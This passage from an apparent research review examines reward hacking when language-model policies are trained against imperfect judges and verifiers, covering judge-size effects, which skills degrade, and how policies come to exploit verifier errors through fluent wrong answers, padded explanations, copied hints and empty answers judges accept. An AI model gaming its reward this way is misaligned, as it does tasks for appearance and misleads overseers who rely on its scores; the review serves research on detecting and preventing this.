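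Across model families, a judge's size was a poor guide to its plateau. With the smaller policy, judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Both policies were Qwen models, so their answers may have been easier for the Qwen judge to grade, but at 3 billion parameters the Qwen and Llama judges had almost the same plateau. *HARVE* (2026) reports that size was also a poor guide to performance among eight scalar reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. When the models compared a good answer with one altered to exploit a known weakness, the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

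### Pairs that contradict the gap account

Wang measured the gap as the judge's lead over the policy, $\mathrm{logit}(\text{AUC}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{policy accuracy})$, where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Under the gap account, exploitation should start no sooner and go no deeper when the lead is larger. Before any run with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, Wang picked two pairs of cells to test this.

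In the first pair, that judge had a lead of 2.40 over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 1.49 over the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Exploitation nevertheless started much sooner where the lead was bigger. The fooled fraction reached 0.3 after 17 steps instead of 45, and it reached 0.5, the threshold chosen in advance, 3.5 times sooner. It also plateaued twice as high. In the second pair, the smaller policy with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge (a lead of 1.76) also reached 0.3 sooner, after 14 steps, compared with 23 for the larger policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge (a lead of 0.99).

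Four of the judges trained both policies, so their results allow a more direct comparison. The gap account implies that the larger policy should exploit each judge sooner. It reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 later under three of them, and only slightly sooner under the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Under that judge, the larger policy reached 0.5 about twice as fast, around step 90 compared with roughly step 190. The decision rule fixed in advance counted this as an effect of policy size under the strong judge. Wang did not adopt that verdict because both policies level off just below 0.5 with this judge, so small fluctuations determine when, or whether, a run crosses that threshold. That reason is sensible, but it means setting aside a pre-registered result that favoured the gap account.

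AUC doesn't explain the differences between the two policies either. Three of the larger policy's plateaus were somewhat lower than the smaller policy's, and the fourth was equal after a correction for misread answers. If AUC alone determined the plateaus, the larger policy's would have been higher, because all four judges had a lower AUC on its answers.

Twelve cells are too few to separate the accounts statistically. The gap is the judge's AUC on the logit scale minus a constant for each policy, so with only two policies, the gap and the AUC move closely together. Their correlations with the plateau differ by 0.38, with an interval from 0 to 0.95, and their correlations with onset differ by 0.36, with an interval that also reaches zero. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the cells as independent even though the same judges and policies appear in several of them.

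### Whether the policies learned any arithmetic

In every cell where Wang logged how many of the policy's held-out answers the judge accepted, the number rose during training. Accuracy on those problems barely improved. The largest average gain in any cell, at any point in training, was 3.7 percentage points, about one standard error. Policies trained with weak judges got much worse. With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

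The accepted wrong answers were mostly ordinary, fluent solutions. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted the answer. In a sample of 220 accepted answers, the first error was most often a wrong plan for solving the problem (127 cases) and next most often an arithmetic slip (54). In nearly every cell, wrong answers that passed were shorter than those that failed, so the policies did not succeed by writing more.

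The share of correct answers among those sampled for training rose early in 11 of the 12 cells. Training draws answers at random from the policy's distribution, whereas the held-out test used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A policy can therefore do better in training, without improving on the test, by giving its most probable answer more consistently.

Wang checked this at step 50 with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. Accuracy on randomly sampled answers had risen by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one. With greedy decoding, the gains were 0.4 and 3.5 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Two other conditions with rising training accuracy showed the same pattern, so most of the early gain came from sharper sampling.

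The lack of real improvement could also have come from training that was too short to teach anything, so Wang repeated it with the answer key as the reward. The larger policy's greedy accuracy rose by 5.4 points (interval 1.3 to 9.6) on a larger set of 500 problems, so the judges' scores had caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so it might not have improved much under any reward. But after 150 steps with the answer key it still solved 32% of the original held-out problems, so the falls to 9% and 2% under the weakest judges came from the judges' scores. This control had only two runs per policy.

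### The one judge smaller than its policy

Only one of the twelve cells had a judge smaller than its policy, and that cell differed from the others in too many other ways to be a fair test. Wang first tried a 0.5-billion-parameter judge from the policy's own family, but its AUC of 0.581 was below the preset minimum of 0.60. The replacement was a 0.6-billion-parameter model from the newer Qwen3 series, which uses a different chat format. It was nearly as good at the task as the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, solving 58.5% of the held-out problems to the policy's 61%.

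The comparison was with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge and the same policy. Exploitation began at about the same time, and the plateaus were 0.98 and 0.97. Wang saw no evidence of a gap effect here, but a plateau of 0.97 leaves almost no room for a smaller judge to do worse. The result also weakens the link between AUC and exploitation. The Qwen3 judge had nearly the same AUC as the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge on this policy's answers, yet exploitation started almost twice as fast with the Qwen3 judge and went further. The experiment as a whole therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly less capable than the policies they train.

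### Evidence that more capable policies exploit more

The gap account has better support outside language modelling. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions for four kinds of simulated task. They kept each reward function fixed and trained agents whose parameter counts varied by a factor of a hundred to ten thousand, depending on the task.

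In one task, the agent controls a car that has to join a motorway from a slip road. The aim is to keep journeys short, but the reward measures the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road so that nobody on the motorway had to brake. Average speed went up, but so did the average journey time, because the stopped car never arrived.

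In five of the nine cases, the agents' true performance fell as they earned more of the flawed reward, and in four of these it fell abruptly at a certain size. Pan and colleagues call these jumps phase transitions and warn that extrapolating from smaller agents would have missed them. Other kinds of capability also mattered. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the flawed reward stayed about the same. Wang acknowledges that an experiment with two policy sizes cannot rule out a size threshold like those Pan and colleagues found.

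In the other four cases, the flaw did no such harm. In an Atari game, larger agents rewarded for surviving while firing as little as possible mostly flew better, and their game scores also rose. Greater capability made things worse only where the reward had a flaw that a more capable agent could exploit. The experiment used small control networks with hand-written rewards, so it did not test a learned reward model with unknown errors.

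Some of the most relevant evidence on language models comes from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, by Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, in which the policies write short stories. Wang describes an earlier version as finding that the reward model's size mattered most, even when it was far larger than the policy. The October 2026 version claims only that reward model size is "a major driver" of the results. When the judges gave a verdict without reasoning first, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's gold Elo rating from 1467 to 1630, so the gains continued after the judge became larger than the policy. But in a fit over all the runs with judges that didn't reason first, doubling the judge's size was associated with 136 extra points and doubling the policy's size with 176. The policy figure doesn't measure exploitation,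 because larger models probably write better stories to begin with.

The timing of the decline is more informative about exploitation. With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy had its best gold rating around step 130. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and two smaller policies peaked near the end of the record, at about step 460. The gap account predicts this order. But with a judge of the same size that did not reason first, the 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 450. Each curve comes from a single run, so the pattern could be partly chance.

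Other experiments with language models do not show that larger policies exploit the reward more. The two policies that Gao and colleagues compared peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all exploited the same weak verifier. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite trend. With one reward design, the rate of reward hacking fell from 25.5% at 2 billion parameters to 11.9% at 32 billion.

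Capability may have two opposing effects, which would reconcile these results. A stronger policy can reach exploits that a weaker one can't, but it can also earn the reward more often by answering correctly. Under GRPO, a wrong answer that passes gets little advantage if most other answers in its group are correct and also pass. Consistent with this, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found exploitation only on problems that the policy rarely solved. The same effect might explain why the larger of the two GSM8K policies was slower to exploit most of its judges.

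### Why accuracy on a test set is not enough

Whether the judge's quality explains the results depends on how quality is defined. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often than those that didn't, at every size, on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet they trained the worse policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, an earlier checkpoint of a judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%.

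A fixed test set does not include the answers the policy will learn to write. Late in one run, the policy's rating by its own judge kept rising while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. The gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured policies trained by judges that also gave no reasoning. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it preferred the stories from those policies in only 42.

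Lyu and colleagues also found that policies exploited the more accurate of two judges more often. They treat the risk as depending on both how often the policy produces a particular kind of bad answer and how often the judge accepts it. A serious flaw in a judge does little harm if the policy almost never writes anything that triggers it. This differs from both accounts, because neither the judge's average accuracy nor its lead over the policy directly measures how well the policy's habits match the judge's errors.

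The data behind a reward model matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much a policy can improve when its reward model learned from $M$ comparisons. In their simplified model, gold rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each possible answer has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a given prompt. If the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, its expected gain in gold reward satisfies

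$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The term with $M$ arises because the comparisons cover a limited number of answers. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ different answers, and on average no more than $2pM$ of those are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than find the best of these. The highest of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. If every answer is relevant ($p = 1$), going from 1,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit only from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$.

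Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula's shape with a 4-billion-parameter policy, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and the shape fitted well. The formula has no separate term for the policy's ability, which is more consistent with the judge account than the gap account. The policy's ability could still affect the result through $\sigma$, the spread in quality among the answers. The formula also limits only the possible gain, so a stronger policy could still exploit a reward model's errors sooner.

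### What a clean test would need

The most important missing test would use a judge from the policy's own family that is clearly worse than the policy at the task but grades well enough at the start to leave room for exploitation to get worse. The 0.5-billion-parameter judge that Wang rejected shows how hard it is to meet both conditions. Giving the judge hints or reference answers for some of the problems might help, because it would change how accurately the judge grades without changing how well it solves problems unaided.

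Wang also proposes training both policies against every judge, adding at least three sizes of judge from two or more new families, and repeating the experiment on a second task. Detecting the abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues saw would require more than two policy sizes. Researchers would also need to measure the judge's accuracy on each policy's own answers, and measure it again as training changes those answers. At small scale, this would take little compute. A new cell of four runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy took between 2.5 and 4.4 hours on an A100 data-centre graphics processor.

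## Which skills degrade first

Wang's experiment measured one skill, arithmetic word problems, and the weakest judges nearly destroyed it in the smaller policy. To find out which skills degrade first, researchers would have to test many skills repeatedly during the same training run. Most published comparisons test a policy only before and after training. They can show which skills fell furthest, but those skills may have started falling late.

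A disappointing score after training may also mean that the policy got worse, or only that it improved less than it would have with a different reward model. The policy has lost a skill only in the first case, and comparisons between two reward models often don't show which case occurred.

### What InstructGPT lost and kept

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) tested InstructGPT on public benchmarks at each stage of training. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter policy, which they trained against a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Each test prompt included solved examples.

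| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-3 | After human-written answers | After PPO | After PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | Answering questions about a passage, or noticing that it has no answer | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | Comparing and calculating with numbers in a passage | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC | Follow-up questions about a passage | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
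| WMT 2015 | French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense: choosing the likeliest continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Winograd | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| RTE | Whether a conclusion follows from a passage | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST | Whether a snippet of text is positive or negative | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

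Scores fell sharply on reading comprehension, translation and the pronoun test, although the pronoun test has only 104 questions. Ouyang and colleagues also list HellaSwag among the losses, but the reward model had little to do with that loss. The HellaSwag score dropped by five points when the model learned from human-written answers, before any reinforcement learning, and was almost two points higher after PPO. About a third of the translation loss also came at the earlier stage. These splits are approximate because the PPO runs started from a slightly different model, trained with fewer passes over the human-written answers and with some pretraining text mixed in.

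Some of the fall in reading comprehension scores may come from a change of style. SQuAD, DROP and QuAC score an answer by its F1, which is high only if the answer contains the words of a short reference answer and few others. Suppose the reference is "25 to 44" and the policy replies, "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44." The reply is correct, but only three of its twelve words match, so its F1 is 0.4 out of 1. A policy that has learned to give full, conversational answers could lose points this way without getting worse at reading. The solved examples in the prompt show the expected format, which should limit the effect.

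The same reward model trained all three sizes of policy, so the results give a rough check on whether larger policies lose more. Averaged over SQuAD, DROP, QuAC and translation, the 1.3-billion-parameter policy ended PPO 7.1 points below the GPT-3 model of its size, the 6-billion policy 4.9 points below, and the 175-billion policy 12.0 points below. The largest policy had higher scores to lose, but that can't fully explain its drop, because it finished below the 6-billion policy on all of these benchmarks except DROP. This hints that skills suffer when a policy is much larger than its reward model, but there is only one result per size, and the largest run may have differed in other ways, such as its learning rate.

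Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates repaired most of the damage. Scores on SQuAD, QuAC and HellaSwag returned to GPT-3's level or rose above it, and those on DROP and translation regained about three quarters of what they had lost. The repair was less complete when the prompts had no solved examples, with DROP regaining only about 15% of its loss. Most of that loss had come from training on the human-written answers. Contractors liked the answers from the mixed training about as much as those from plain PPO.

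A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its usual value on the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, using the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover, and the reward dropped considerably.

Other skills improved. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the largest policy's share of true answers rose from 28% to about 76%. Its summaries of news articles also became more similar to the reference summaries, although nearly all of that gain came before PPO.

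### A larger reward model does not help every skill

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained the same 9-billion-parameter GLM policy separately against reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, both fitted to the same mixture of chat, mathematics and code. The table gives the results with PPO and 16 sampled answers per prompt.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
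|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 48.2 | 52.8 | 53.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 27.8 | 31.5 | 33.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 21.0 | 24.3 | 25.0 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 85.3 | 85.5 | 87.2 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 71.4 | 71.1 | 69.4 |

Neither reward model made the policy worse at reasoning. The smaller one produced smaller gains, but the difference was never more than 1.7 points. On GSM8K, for example, the policy trained with the smaller model didn't improve, but it didn't get worse either.

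MMLU was the only score in the table to fall, and it fell further with the larger reward model. Hou and colleagues describe this as a larger alignment tax, meaning a fall in benchmark scores caused by training on preferences, but the evidence for it is thin. With GRPO instead of PPO, still with 16 answers per prompt, MMLU ended at 72.2 with the small reward model and 71.4 with the large one, so neither run lowered the score. With GRPO and four answers per prompt, MMLU ended higher with the large reward model, at 72.0 compared with 70.3. Because the better reward model changes from one setup to another, the differences may be mostly noise.

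The smaller reward model had a clearer advantage on AlignBench, which tests how well answers match human preferences. Hou and colleagues, who left out the benchmark's mathematics and Chinese reasoning questions, suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the human preference data. If so, the extra capacity did harm where the labels were a matter of taste, even though it helped on questions with right or wrong answers.

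Hou and colleagues also kept the reward model fixed and enlarged the policy. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench shrank from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for one of about 200 billion, roughly six times the size of the reward model. Gains also shrank with policy size when the reward model itself had 200 billion parameters, so a small reward model can't be the only cause. Larger policies usually start with higher scores and have less left to gain. Hou and colleagues suspect that errors in the reward models contribute too, but they did not separate these explanations.

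A reward model's skill can be narrow, as a further test shows. Hou and colleagues built *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution as well as its final answer. They could label steps automatically only in mathematics, where they checked how often solutions that continued from a step reached the right answer. For other tasks, they trained the models on final outcomes alone.

When choosing among 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the process reward models beat ordinary ones at every size. On other tasks, the results were inconsistent. The 9-billion-parameter version did better than its ordinary counterpart on LiveCodeBench and worse on GPQA, while the 32-billion version did the opposite. Because of this, Hou and colleagues didn't train any policies against them. The test therefore shows that these reward models don't carry over well to new tasks, but not how training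 against them would affect a policy's skills.

### A large loss under a large reward model

*Nemotron-Cascade* also tested the policies trained with its 7- and 72-billion-parameter reward models on mathematics and programming. The smaller reward model, which had made the 7-billion-parameter policy's answers longer, led to about 3% lower accuracy on AIME 2025, while programming scores differed by less than 1%. Both scores come from trained policies, so the gap in mathematics could be damage from the smaller reward model, a benefit from the larger one, or both.

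Training against the smaller reward model was also prone to collapse. NVIDIA's team extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 by changing how it averaged the loss and compressing extreme rewards. The policy's ArenaHard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, while its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 52.6% to 51.2% and its programming scores barely changed. So a policy could train nearly three times as long against a reward model of its own size without an obvious loss in mathematics or code, as long as the run stayed stable.

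The biggest drop that NVIDIA reports at this stage of training was on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Under the 72-billion-parameter reward model, an 8-billion-parameter policy fell from 66.3 to 45.5, and a 14-billion-parameter one from 68.6 to 56.2. Almost all other scores improved. On one version of LiveCodeBench, the same policies gained 10.7 and 9.1 points, even though the training prompts contained no mathematics or competitive programming. NVIDIA attributes such gains to less repetitive and less wordy reasoning.

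The team attributes the drop on IFEval to training prompts that resembled those in the benchmark, combined with a reward model that favoured qualities people like but that can conflict with strict instructions. A later training stage directly rewarded following such instructions, and the finished models scored 83.7 and 81.9. The reward model was much larger than either policy, so a severe loss can occur even when the reward model is not small.

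### Facts, confidence and bias

The benchmarks so far mostly test reasoning or the use of a given text. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested plain recall with 3,000 short factual questions in Chinese. Most of the models it compared did significantly worse after further training for chat than in their pretrained versions. Scores fell by 47% for the Baichuan2 model with 7 billion parameters and by 28% for the one with 13 billion.

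The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from roughly 26 to 14 on a measure that combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Most of this drop must come from the answers the chat version gave, rather than from more frequent refusals. It declined to answer 22% of the questions, but if it had attempted them and got them right as often as the others, its score would have been only 16.

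It is unknown how much reward models contribute to this, because He et al. did not separate the effects of fine-tuning on written answers from those of reinforcement learning. They also don't report reward model sizes. Their finding is compatible with InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA, because a model can learn to avoid popular falsehoods while becoming worse at recalling obscure facts.

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. He et al. found that every model they tested was overconfident when it stated a confidence above 50%, and that larger models were better calibrated. They compared finished models with one another, so their results do not show whether training against a reward model made calibration worse.

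Ouyang and colleagues measured a model's certainty before and after training, as part of a test for gender bias. They compared the probabilities it gave to two sentences that differ only in a pronoun, such as "he had completed the repair" and "she had completed the repair". The entropy is 1 bit if the model gives both the same probability and 0 if it is certain of one. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the average entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.50 after training on human-written answers. It was 0.62 after PPO, and 0.74 after PPO with pretraining text mixed in. This measures certainty rather than calibration, because neither sentence is the correct one. Still, the largest increase in unwarranted certainty came from the human-written answers, not the reward model.

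DeepMind's dialogue system Sparrow shows that training can improve one quality without making another worse. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained its 70-billion-parameter policy against reward models for human preference and a model that predicted whether an answer broke a given rule. Raters preferred Sparrow to baselines without this training. It also broke the rules less often than the baselines did, in 8% of the conversations where people tried to make it do so.

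Glaese and colleagues found that their training could amplify biases that appear only across many answers. A dialogue system might, for instance, give answers that are each acceptable but together favour one group. A reward model that scores one answer at a time cannot detect such a bias.

### When the decline begins

A few experiments measured skills during training. Ouyang and colleagues tracked SQuAD and DROP scores for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, with pretraining text mixed in, over runs of twice the usual length. Both scores started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The pretraining text slowed the loss but didn't stop it, and neither score clearly fell before the other.

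Hou and colleagues found that scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly and then levelled off rather than declining, while the reward kept climbing.

The clearest sequence of skill loss comes from an experiment without a reward model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a single geometry problem, rewarding any response whose final answer was correct. The model sometimes gave the right answer without any reasoning, and training made such responses more common. The average response shrank from 511 tokens to 46 over 58 steps, mostly in the first 20.

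Accuracy on other problems fell later, from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC (a school mathematics competition), from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500, and from 30.7% to 21.9% on OlympiadBench. The paper recommends using response length as an early warning that a policy is degenerating.

This problem was deliberately chosen as a bad case, and its reward came from an exact check of the answer, not from a small or inaccurate reward model. Training on a single problem that the model could already solve fairly often usually preserved or improved its accuracy elsewhere. Length is also an imperfect warning sign. It can move in either direction, since NVIDIA's smaller reward model made answers longer. A change can also be harmless or even useful, as when NVIDIA's policies reasoned more briefly and became better at mathematics.

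### Testing the possible orderings

The table brings these results together. It counts a skill as fallen only if the policy scored lower than it had before training.

| Study | Policy | Reward model | Skills that fell | Skills that held or rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | 175B | 6B | Reading comprehension, translation, pronouns | Truthfulness, sentiment, drawing conclusions from a passage |
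| Hou and colleagues | 9B | 9B | MMLU with PPO, by 0.3 | Mathematics, science, programming |
| Hou and colleagues | 9B | 32B | MMLU with PPO, by 2.0 | Mathematics, science, programming |
| Hou and colleagues | 200B | 32B | – | Average of mathematics, science and programming, up 1.9 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 7B | 7B | Unclear; AIME 2025 about 3% lower than with a 72B reward model | Programming within 1% of the result with a 72B reward model |
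| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 8B, 14B | 72B | Strict instruction following | Mathematics, programming, general knowledge, chat |
| He and colleagues | Various | Not reported | Factual recall, in most models | – |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | 1.5B | None (answer check) | Response length, then mathematics | – |

Only two rows have a reward model with clearly fewer parameters than the policy. One shows large losses in reading and translation, and the other shows smaller gains in reasoning. The two studies tested different skills, so their results don't conflict, but they are weak evidence for any general order in which skills degrade.

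A policy may first lose the skills that its reward model cannot check, because mistakes in them don't lower the reward, but this explains only some of the results. It fits the loss of strict instruction following under NVIDIA's reward model, and of the arithmetic that Wang's weak judges graded badly. But NVIDIA's policies improved at mathematics and programming when no training prompt asked for either. They got worse at mathematics when the team used the reward model to score mathematics prompts, so bad grading did more harm than no grading, at least in that case. The MMLU results don't fit well either, since the score fell further with the reward model that was better for reasoning.

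Skills may also degrade sooner the less they resemble the training prompts. InstructGPT's declines in reading comprehension and translation seem to support this. More than 96% of its training data was in English, and almost half of the prompts asked the model to generate text, while less than 5% asked it to answer questions about a given text or extract information from one. Adding pretraining text, which is much more varied, largely restored both skills.

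But classification was almost as rare, at 3.5% of prompts, and the largest policy still judged sentiment as well as before and got better at deciding whether a conclusion follows from a passage. It also seemed better at following instructions in French and answering questions about code, although Ouyang and colleagues give only examples of this. NVIDIA's policies showed the opposite pattern, improving at mathematics and programming, which the team had removed from the prompts, and declining on a benchmark whose prompts resembled those used in training.

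Skills can degrade whether they need long answers or short ones. In the run on a single geometry problem, the policy learned to skip its reasoning and lost all the skills that show only in long answers at once. But reading comprehension and factual recall, where answers are often only a few words long, account for some of the largest losses in the table. Longer answers also do not protect a skill. The policy that trained against NVIDIA's 7-billion-parameter reward model wrote more than the one that trained against the 72-billion-parameter model, and was worse at mathematics.

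These experiments therefore do not establish an order in which skills degrade. They fit somewhat better with the idea that a skill is at risk when it needs a style of answer that the reward model discourages. A reward model that favours full, friendly answers would put at risk the skills of extracting short answers from a passage and keeping to strict word limits, but it could leave mathematical skill unchanged or even improve it. This would apply to large reward models as well as small ones. Because the idea came from the same results it explains, it needs to be tested on new ones. A good test would train a policy against a much smaller reward model and, every few steps, measure a dozen skills and the reward model's accuracy at grading each of them.

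## Skills lost because the policy exploits the reward model's errors

A policy can lose a skill just because the reward model discourages the style of answer the skill needs. The loss can be much worse when the reward model also gives high scores to wrong answers, even if it is right most of the time.

### One group of four answers

Suppose a policy being trained with GRPO samples four answers to the same problem, and the reward model scores each between 0 and 1. The invented scores below have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.32. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. The last column shows the advantages the answers would have received if an answer key had scored them.

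| Answer | Score | Advantage | Advantage with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, well explained | 0.9 | +1.09 | +1 |
| Wrong, but fluent | 0.8 | +0.78 | −1 |
| Correct, but terse | 0.4 | −0.47 | +1 |
| Wrong and muddled | 0.1 | −1.41 | −1 |

The reward model correctly ranks three of the four possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Its one mistake is enough to make the fluent wrong answer more likely and the terse correct answer less likely. Overall, the advantages still favour correctness, since they sum to +0.62 for the two correct answers and −0.62 for the two wrong ones.

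Training soon makes muddled answers rare. If the policy replaces the muddled answer with a second fluent wrong one, the scores become 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. The mean rises to 0.725 and the standard deviation falls to 0.19. The well-explained correct answer then gets +0.91, each fluent wrong answer +0.39 and the terse correct answer −1.69. The correct answers now total −0.78 and the wrong ones +0.78, so the reward model works against correctness instead of favouring it, even though it would still score every answer exactly as before. It also scores the correct answer higher in only two of the four pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one. By the end of training, most errors made by Wang's arithmetic policies were of this kind, fluent solutions with a wrong result.

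### When accepted errors crowd out correct answers

Adding up advantages is only a rough guide, because all answers depend on the same weights, so making one answer more likely affects the others too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives an exact condition for a simpler case, in which a verifier marks each answer as right or wrong and accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so the policy is correct $p(1-q)$ of the time. If training raises $p$ from 50% to 60% while $q$ rises from 20% to 40%, the reward improves but the share of correct answers drops from 40% to 36%.

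Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the directions in which the weights have to move to make correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely (formally, the gradients of their log-probabilities). With very small training steps, $q$ grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) \;+\; q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. Learning to lay out solutions neatly might do this, if neatness helps wrong solutions pass more than it helps right ones. The second term is never negative and grows with $q$, so exploitation tends to reinforce itself. In simulations with a small artificial policy, correctness improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell throughout when 50% were wrong.

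Moya and colleagues then trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that began wrongly but ended correctly. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the policy's answers to test prompts, and 2.2% of them were correct. The verifier gave correct answers and copied hints the same score, so a policy can learn to give wrong answers even if the reward model doesn't prefer them. Copying presumably won because it is easier than applying the rules. The conditions also favoured copying, because the team had already fine-tuned the model on a mixture that included copied hints.

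A developer could not have discovered from the training data that the verifier was accepting wrong answers. If two tasks had the same prompts and verifier, but every accepted answer was right in one and some were wrong in the other, training would produce the same answers and verdicts in both. A monitor that uses only those could not tell the tasks apart without some outside information about correctness. When the team obtained true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers and used them to adjust each update, the policy reached 95.2% correct.

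In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used a task where they could compute the true reward of every answer. A program allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role, and a 4-billion-parameter policy has to explain which features determined the decision. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to guarantee the outcome. Citing extra features never lowers that score, so the policy padded its explanations. By late training it cited about eight features where three might have been enough. The verifier's score reached 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.87.

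A verifier that checked only the decision did no better than chance at telling good explanations from bad ones, while the padding-prone verifier preferred the worse explanation only about a fifth of the time. Yet the decision-only verifier did less harm, leaving the true score at 0.71. The policy's decisions were nearly always right, so its answers all scored the same and 137 of the 150 training steps gave it no learning signal. Random errors in reading the explanations weakened learning but produced no hack, as expected from Gao and colleagues' analysis of noise. An LLM judge did no visible harm. Arunkumar and colleagues found damage from the padding-prone verifier in all ten of their replication runs. The damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them, but its size varied too much to predict.

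### Which errors the policy finds

Lyu and colleagues turned their account of risk, in which both the policy's habits and the judge's errors matter, into a prediction. If a policy produces $N$ answers per training step, a share $\hat p$ of them follow some bad pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern at a rate $\mathrm{FPR}$, then training rewards it on average

$$N \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

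times per step. They call this number the pattern's exposure, and they measured it before training began.

One study tracked 14 patterns, all of them empty answers such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters, and the seven judges, which compared its answers with a reference answer, ranged from 0.5 to 35 billion. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and each time it started with the one that had the highest exposure. It started with the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of those 12 runs. In a follow-up, the researchers taught the policy just two patterns, which the judge accepted 61% and 90% of the time. The policy exploited the pattern accepted 61% of the time because it produced that pattern several times as often as the other.

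Exposure also determines when a pattern starts to spread quickly. This typically happened after training had rewarded the pattern a few hundred times, so doubling its exposure roughly halved the time it took. Exposure does not predict what happens afterwards. In three of four follow-up runs with this kind of pairing, the other pattern later displaced the first. Once one exploit appears in most of a group's responses, it raises the group's average score, and only something the judge accepts even more readily can still earn a positive advantage.

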